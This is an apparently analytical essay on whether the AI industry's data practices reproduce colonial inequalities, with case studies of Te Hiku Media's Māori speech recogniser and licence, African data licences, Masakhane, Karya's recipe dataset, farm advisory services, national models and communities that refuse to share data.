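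Shared language fits the pattern in the table better than past colonial rule does. Britain ruled Kenya and Nigeria, but those countries' main customers are American. Chinese companies buy from Chinese speakers at home and in Malaysia and Singapore. A need for workers who can read the material and follow instructions would explain why French companies go to Madagascar while American ones go to Kenya. Wages and company size alone would not explain this. Colonial rule is still a distant cause, because it is why so many people in Abidjan speak French.

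Researchers could test whether colonial rule affects the trade in data work beyond leaving a shared language by comparing countries that share a language but had different rulers. For example, French is the official language of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which Belgium ruled, and of Côte d'Ivoire, which France ruled. If French companies buy data work as readily from Congo as from Côte d'Ivoire, after accounting for wages and internet access, a shared language is enough to explain the pattern. If they clearly prefer France's former colonies, old business networks or legal systems probably matter as well. Trade economists routinely estimate the effects of a common language and past colonial rule separately, and the same method should work here.

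Some evidence points away from colonial ties. Rest of World's *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce* reports that many of the subcontractors that receive work from Africa are in the United Arab Emirates, which never had colonies there. In *Where does AI come from?*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) followed supply chains through France, Madagascar and Venezuela. They found familiar patterns of exclusion in every form of outsourcing, but pay, job security and conditions varied with the structure of the supply chain. A worker's prospects therefore depend partly on the form of the contract, and neither a colonial past nor the size of the buyer determines that form.

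*The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) examines flows of raw materials as well as data work, and concludes that the AI industry perpetuates inherited global inequalities. "Inherited" seems to fit the evidence. It means that colonial history helped shape the inequalities the industry started from, without implying that today's companies behave like colonisers.

### Chinese models that anyone can download

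Chinese companies now make several of the most widely used open-weight language models. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its internal numbers, so anyone with a suitable computer can download and run it. Most of the colonial theories were developed before such models were common, so the models are a useful test of the theories.

Suppose a group of clinics in Nairobi downloads a Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and runs it on its own machines. Alibaba receives no patient data from this, so the theory of data colonialism doesn't apply to the clinics' use of the model. It applies only to the developers' collection of text for training, and the same criticism would apply to an American model.

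Under Kwet's theory, the answer is mixed. American companies have lost control of one layer, the software, though they probably designed the chips. The clinics would also have to own their computers to get the full benefit. Kwet warned that the freedom to study and change a program means little when it runs in a large company's cloud, and many organisations that use open-weight models rent computers from such companies.

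Someone applying a theory of coloniality would examine the model's answers. Chinese developers train their models to follow Chinese censorship rules, so a user in Nairobi might get an evasive reply about Taiwan even without paying Alibaba or sending it any data. Quijano's followers care most about this kind of foreign influence over knowledge, although the foreign power here isn't Western.

Competition explains the free release more easily than any of these theories. A company that is behind the market leaders can attract users and programmers by giving away what the leaders sell. Free products can still do harm, as Microsoft's dealings with South African schools suggest. But the clinics can keep their copy whatever Alibaba does next, whereas Facebook could withdraw Free Basics from a country at any time.

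Figures on who adopts these models would be informative. If developers in Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire choose Chinese models just because they are cheap and good, then ties inherited from colonial rule do not determine whose software a country uses. The colonial reading would be stronger if Chinese suppliers tied the models to loans, network contracts or diplomatic favours. Dependence could also grow without such conditions, if users came to rely on new versions that the developer then stopped publishing.

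## What have affected communities built instead, and does it work?

A clinic in Nairobi that chooses between an American and a Chinese model depends on a foreign developer either way. Some communities have tried to avoid this dependence by building their own datasets, speech systems and language models, often with money from governments, foundations or the companies they criticise. To judge these projects, we need to know who controls them, how well they work, and whether they can continue after their first grant ends.

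### Māori speech and the guardianship licence

Scientists who share data usually try to make it "FAIR": findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of indigenous scholars and advocates, proposed the CARE principles as a complement.

- Collective benefit: a community should gain from the use of data about it.
- Authority to control: the community should decide who may use the data and for what.
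- Responsibility: users should be able to show how their work supports the community.
- Ethics: users should weigh harms and benefits by the community's own values, and consider later uses too.

CARE is voluntary. Te Hiku Media, a charity and radio station that belongs to five Māori tribes in New Zealand's far north, has put similar ideas into a licence and a working product. It has been archiving its broadcasts, including interviews with elders, since 1990. It needed a speech recogniser to transcribe the archive, and recordings with matching text to train the recogniser. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) describes how Te Hiku collected more than 300 hours of such recordings in ten days.

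The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words spoken

Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that Te Hiku's error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent while its training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours and its engineers switched to a newer type of model. NVIDIA, whose software Te Hiku used, gives an accuracy of 92 per cent for Māori in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. For speech that mixes Māori and English, an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University (2026) gives 82 per cent.

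A lower error rate does not always mean a better speech recogniser. Many northern speakers pronounce "wh" as "h", so that *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", but they still spell it with "wh". One new version of the recogniser had a lower error rate overall but sometimes spelled words as they sounded, turning *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", which is gibberish. Te Hiku's language specialists can hold back a release, and they held back this one. A company that looked only at the average error rate would probably have released it. The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English had caused the fault, and fixed it by adding about 90 hours of regional Māori speech and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between the languages.

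Te Hiku's staff also distrust the standard tests. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, examines the Māori part of FLEURS, a widely used speech test. Its sentences are translations from Wikipedia, with grammatical mistakes typical of learners. Only four people seem to have recorded them, and two had poor pronunciation. A recogniser could therefore score worse on FLEURS because it was designed for good Māori. Te Hiku's own test starts from four native speakers born before 1930 and adds younger speakers, New Zealand English and mixed speech. This test suits Te Hiku's purpose better, but Te Hiku is then building the recogniser, writing the test and scoring the results. There seems to be no published comparison with the leading commercial recognisers of 2026.

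Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, allows people to use the data only for the benefit of Māori. In an abstract for a talk at the University of Cambridge, Te Hiku acknowledges the value of open-source technology but adds that colonisation has affected indigenous people's ability to use it. If anyone may take a dataset, the organisations with the most engineers and computers can do the most with it. The licence doesn't keep all outsiders away. *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022) consulted Te Hiku and placed its own data under the same licence.

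### The quarrel over Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* puts the Māori share at 1,381 hours. The true amount may be smaller, since OpenAI acknowledged that most of its supposedly Welsh translation data was really English. Four members of Te Hiku's team responded with a post, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), asking who had given companies access to indigenous data and the right to build on it (quoted in Willison, 2023).

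OpenAI gave Whisper away, so the complaint cannot only be about profit. Giving it away also made it practically impossible for Māori to set conditions on its use.

The guardianship licence could not have prevented this. It binds people who get data from Te Hiku, but a company that copies Māori broadcasts from the web never agrees to it, so the licence protects Te Hiku's archive much better than it protects the language. Copyright law determines whether the company may copy the broadcasts, but that law differs between countries and courts are still working it out.

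ChatGPT now writes fluent Māori of the kind that schools teach, which also weakens the argument that Māori need control to get good technology for the standard language. It is less useful to speakers of dialects. Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, and his student Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from under eight hours of recordings by one woman, Ngaringi Katipa. Its word error rate was 6.78 per cent. When 68 fluent speakers tried to tell the synthetic voice from a human one, they were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of the listeners were Katipa's relatives, so strangers might find it harder.

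Under ordinary law the voice belongs to Katipa, but Keegan says that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective. He has not released it publicly and is discussing its guardianship with her three tribes. Google paid for part of the work without conditions, and a New Zealand company donated a year of hosting. When that ends, the tribes will need another arrangement, though the software can run on an ordinary local machine.

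Te Hiku has steadier funding, but from a single large source. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* reports the New Zealand government's investment in the project. RNZ, the public broadcaster, carries a statement that the funding lasts seven years from 2020, so it is close to its end. The radio station is more than 30 years old and will probably survive, but it may struggle to keep paying speech engineers, who are expensive.

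### Charging those who can pay

Two African licences are meant as a compromise between open data and case-by-case permission. Legal scholars at the University of Pretoria developed the Nwulite Obodo licence, which gives users in Africa and other developing regions easier terms than users in rich countries. Users in rich countries are supposed to share benefits with the community that supplied the data. Lelapa AI, a South African company, wrote the Esethu licence for a collection of isiXhosa speech. Money from commercial users outside Africa is intended to fund more data collection.

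On paper, this answers the objection that open data helps the firms it was meant to counter. In practice, somebody has to notice a breach and prove that a company trained its model on particular recordings, which is hard when companies don't publish their training data. A multinational could also try to qualify for the easier terms through an African subsidiary.

According to *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024), data sovereignty for some Māori means that anyone who uses Māori data must be subject to Māori law, not the colonial government's. A New Zealand court would be unlikely to enforce this requirement against a company in California.

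### Speakers as researchers

Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, began in 2019 as a volunteer network of Africans working on language technology. Under the method its members described in 2020, speakers without formal training worked alongside researchers. These speakers supplied and checked text, trained translation programs with shared code, and judged the translations, whereas professional researchers usually collect a text, train a program and publish its score. The network produced first results for more than 30 languages, and people rated the output for about a third of them. This is close to the political community that Mohamed and colleagues hoped for. It also helped catch bad translations, because a Yoruba speaker could see at once when a high-scoring translation was nonsense.

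However, the network did not control its training data. It trained many of its early programs on JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses publications that later became unavailable because the publisher's terms did not allow such use. The African researchers had used language data without permission, roughly as OpenAI had with Māori speech, though they had far less money than OpenAI.

In India, speakers of smaller languages have been paid to supply text and audio. For *ELR-1000*, Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,060 recipes in ten languages of eastern India, from 368 rural women and 26 men. The contributors used an app from Karya, an organisation that offers data work to rural Indians. They photographed each step of their cooking and later added a caption by voice or text. The app worked offline and gave spoken instructions, as services for people who read little often do.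 But the organisers looked for women who could read and write their language and had a smartphone, so the poorest cooks probably took no part.

Karya paid $8.68 for each approved recipe, or about $9,200 in total. That is cheap for a dataset and good money for many of the women, who had few other ways to earn. Joshi and colleagues do not report how long a recipe took, so we can't compare the pay with the hourly wages in Nairobi. They acknowledge that a flat rate felt unfair to people who recorded elaborate dishes.

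They then asked six language models from 2024 and 2025 to translate recipes into English. Without help, the models often wrote fluent recipes for the wrong dish. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated star fruit as bamboo shoots, and models replaced the silkworms in Bodo recipes with mushrooms or ordinary meat. The translations improved greatly when the prompt included background on the language and sample translations, but Gemini still added a chopping board to one recipe that the cook had not mentioned.

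The test used only three recipes per language. The main judges were also language models, and one of them, a larger Gemini, may have favoured the Gemini model that ranked first. Newer models may do much better. The kind of mistake is still informative, because an English reader would have no reason to suspect that the mushrooms were a mistake.

Joshi and colleagues say their recipes are enough to test models but may be too few to improve them. So the women have an archive and a one-off payment, but whether they get a better translation program depends on what other developers do with the test.

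### Advice for farmers

The AIEP Initiative (Agricultural Information Exchange Platform) set out to build services that people could use straight away. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and GIZ, the German government's development agency, ran it. Five groups of organisations built advice services, including FarmerChat, for small farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. A government adviser in India serves more than 750 farmers, and one in Kenya serves more than 1,000.

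*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) explains how a phone call to such a service works. A woman in Embu County asks in Swahili when to plant her beans. One program turns her speech into text and another translates it into English. The system then fetches a weather forecast and searches a library of farming manuals, and a language model writes an answer from both. Other programs translate the answer into Swahili and read it aloud. She hears it five to eight seconds after asking.

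Each step can introduce an error that the next step processes as if it were correct. A Hindi-speaking farmer's word for "mushroom" came out in English as "mosquitoes", so the system searched for the wrong thing. Translation programs also confused a spelling of the word for paddy with the word for money. Delays were another problem, though one group cut its average wait from about four minutes to just under ten seconds.

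A survey of more than 800 farmers found that they liked the services. The average net promoter score, which is the percentage of farmers who rated their willingness to recommend a service at 9 or 10 minus the percentage who rated it from 0 to 6, was 60. Other digital farm services scored 26 in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. Women were more positive than men. Politeness toward the interviewer may have raised these scores, as it did in Bangalore, but it should have raised the comparison scores too.

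The farmers' circumstances limited how much the advice could help them. Half of those who had not acted on it blamed a lack of money or supplies such as seed. A third of all the farmers surveyed found the information hard to understand, and this was more common among people with less schooling. Thirty per cent of the sample had a university, polytechnic or similar qualification, so the average farmer may struggle more than those surveyed. Nobody has yet measured whether the services raise harvests or incomes.

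Language is still the main weakness. The services handled English, Hindi and Swahili fairly easily, but speech recognition and translation for Gikuyu (also spelled Kikuyu) and Bhojpuri were often too poor to use. Farmers tested the services and local organisations helped build them, but the foundation and the agency chose the teams. Collis and colleagues warn that such services need a way to pay for themselves after the first funding ends.

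### National and regional models

Governments can fund projects for longer than most charities can, and several want models of their own. But state projects can also exclude people, because they usually start from an official list of languages. India's translation programme, Bhashini, concentrates on the 22 languages listed in the constitution, as do the models that the Indian company Sarvam AI released in 2026 with government support. Six of the ten languages in the recipe collection are not among those 22: Ho, Mundari, Sadri, Khortha, Khasi and Kaman-Mishmi.

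The best commercial models already do as well on exams in Hindi as in English, so a national model has little room to beat them in the largest languages. Exam scores don't measure whether a model is cheaper, runs on Indian computers or cannot be withdrawn by a foreign company, but any of these could still make an Indian model worth having.

Latam-GPT, which Chile's national AI centre leads with partners across Latin America, has the same difficulty. Its main languages are Spanish and Portuguese, and leading commercial models perform almost as well in Spanish as in English. Its advantage would have to come from regional knowledge, such as local history and law. Its developers saved a great deal of money by building it on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, but this leaves the region dependent on an outside developer for the next generation of the model.

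Smaller countries are mostly still collecting data. The table compares three projects from 2026.

| | Togo | Senegal | Sri Lanka |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Languages | Kabyè, Ewe and Moba first, about 50 planned | Wolof, Pulaar and Serer | Sinhala, Tamil and English |
| Data | Target of 50 hours of speech and 6,000 translated sentence pairs per language | More than 210 hours of labelled speech | More than 100,000 matching sentences, not yet released in July |
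| Outside partners or funders | United Nations Development Programme | French embassy | Google, at the start |

The Senegalese figures are from allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026). France, the former colonial power, is helping people there use their own languages in place of French. This complicates a simple account of empire, though it also gives France a role in the result. The Sri Lankan data come from a team led by Surangika Ranathunga, a Sri Lankan researcher in New Zealand. She told Massey University's *AI speaks English* that Sri Lanka's government is considering building translation systems and could start from her team's work. An open dataset that a foreign company initially helped fund may therefore end up under local control.

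Togo's project, "Voix du Togo", has drawn the most attention, but it has only started to collect data. It is therefore too early to call it a "blueprint" for how developing nations can assert their cultural sovereignty, as an organisation quoted in *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) does. People register with a phone number and earn money by reading texts aloud, transcribing, translating or checking one another's work (Togonews, 2026). Field agents will visit areas with few phones. Linguists and the communities check the results.

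The targets reported in allAfrica's *Togo* (2026) are modest. Fifty hours is about an eighth of what Te Hiku used for its first recogniser. Developers can now adapt models already trained on other languages, so they need less data than Te Hiku did in 2018, though how much less will vary by language. If the project reaches all 50 languages, most of them would have such tools for the first time, even if the tools were mediocre.

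The choice of languages for the pilot is partly political. Ewe and Kabyè have been Togo's official "national languages" since the 1970s, and Kabyè is the language of the Gnassingbé family, which has ruled since 1967. Moba is spoken in the poor far north, so its inclusion is harder to explain as favouritism. A bigger worry is that a speech recogniser good enough to let a farmer ask about a public service in Ewe could also help officials search recorded calls in Ewe. In 2020 Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, reported that spyware had targeted Togolese clergy and opposition figures. Community checks on data quality do not give anyone a say over how the government uses the recogniser.

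### A goal of 3.4 billion people

In 2026 the Gates Foundation published a commitment with several dozen organisations, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*. Its goal is that within five years an estimated 3.4 billion people will be able to use AI tools in languages that today's models under-represent. The partners include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, as well as Masakhane and Karya. They plan to build shared data under open licences, test models publicly and respect consent and data sovereignty.

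These aims can conflict. An open licence normally lets anyone use the data, while sovereignty as Te Hiku understands it includes the right to refuse access. The commitment calls for responsible collection but doesn't cover what happens when a community wants to share its recordings with a local school and not with Amazon. Te Hiku is not listed as a partner.

A target that counts people also favours large languages. The partners could reach nearly nine-tenths of their 3.4 billion goal without supporting any language that has fewer than a million speakers, even if the goal includes all of the roughly 375 million people whose first languages are that small. They could reasonably defend starting where the most people will benefit. The commitment also does not define how well a tool must work before its users count towards the target.

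The same foundation paid for AIEP and now sets a goal for researchers it may also fund. A network such as Masakhane may find it hard to turn down a project it considers badly chosen, the ethical paradox that Lazem and colleagues described. The alternative might be no money at all. Collis and colleagues expect too little private investment in these languages because they have low commercial value, and Facebook's staffing in Myanmar suggests they are right.

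### Why some communities say no

Some people do not want to be included in AI, or not on the terms offered, though most criticism of AI's language gap assumes that they do. At a summit in November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig compared today's data systems to the Doctrine of Discovery, the legal idea European powers used to claim other peoples' lands. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports Craig's fear that if Māori keep giving their data to companies that "don't care about us", the value of that data will leave the community.

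Communities have reasons besides value to protect their knowledge. Some of it, such as the Turtle dreaming among the Yolngu, is meant for particular people, and a public model trained on a story cannot restrict it to them. Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI researcher, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that many communities refuse to work with a handful of large corporations, partly to protect sacred or sensitive knowledge.

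Bad tools can also damage a language that people are trying to revive. About 71,000 people speak Māori fluently, and about 190,000 can hold a conversation in it. Learners may not notice when a phone mispronounces a word, and there are enough of them for the mistake to spread. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, complained to Scoop (2024) that global companies had no proficient Māori speakers working on their tools. Te Hiku had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data, and Jones said "it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori".

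It is less clear who decides on behalf of Māori. A deaf Māori viewer might want captions from whichever company makes them first, while tribal leaders might prefer to wait. The Waikato team's discussions with three tribes show one way to settle such questions, but a speaker who disagrees with the outcome still has to accept it.

Some peoples also lose more than others by refusing to share recordings. Nearly all Māori speak English, so they can still use a phone that doesn't support Māori. Many of the people who contributed recipes in eastern India spoke only their own language. If their community refused, they might have no voice assistant at all, which could matter a lot to someone who needs medical advice.

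Running Wolf suggests a middle course, an indigenous data cooperative that would pay communities for their data and speed up research. Members could license some recordings and keep others private. The cooperative's bargaining power would depend on holding data that companies cannot take from the web, such as an offline archive of elders' voices.
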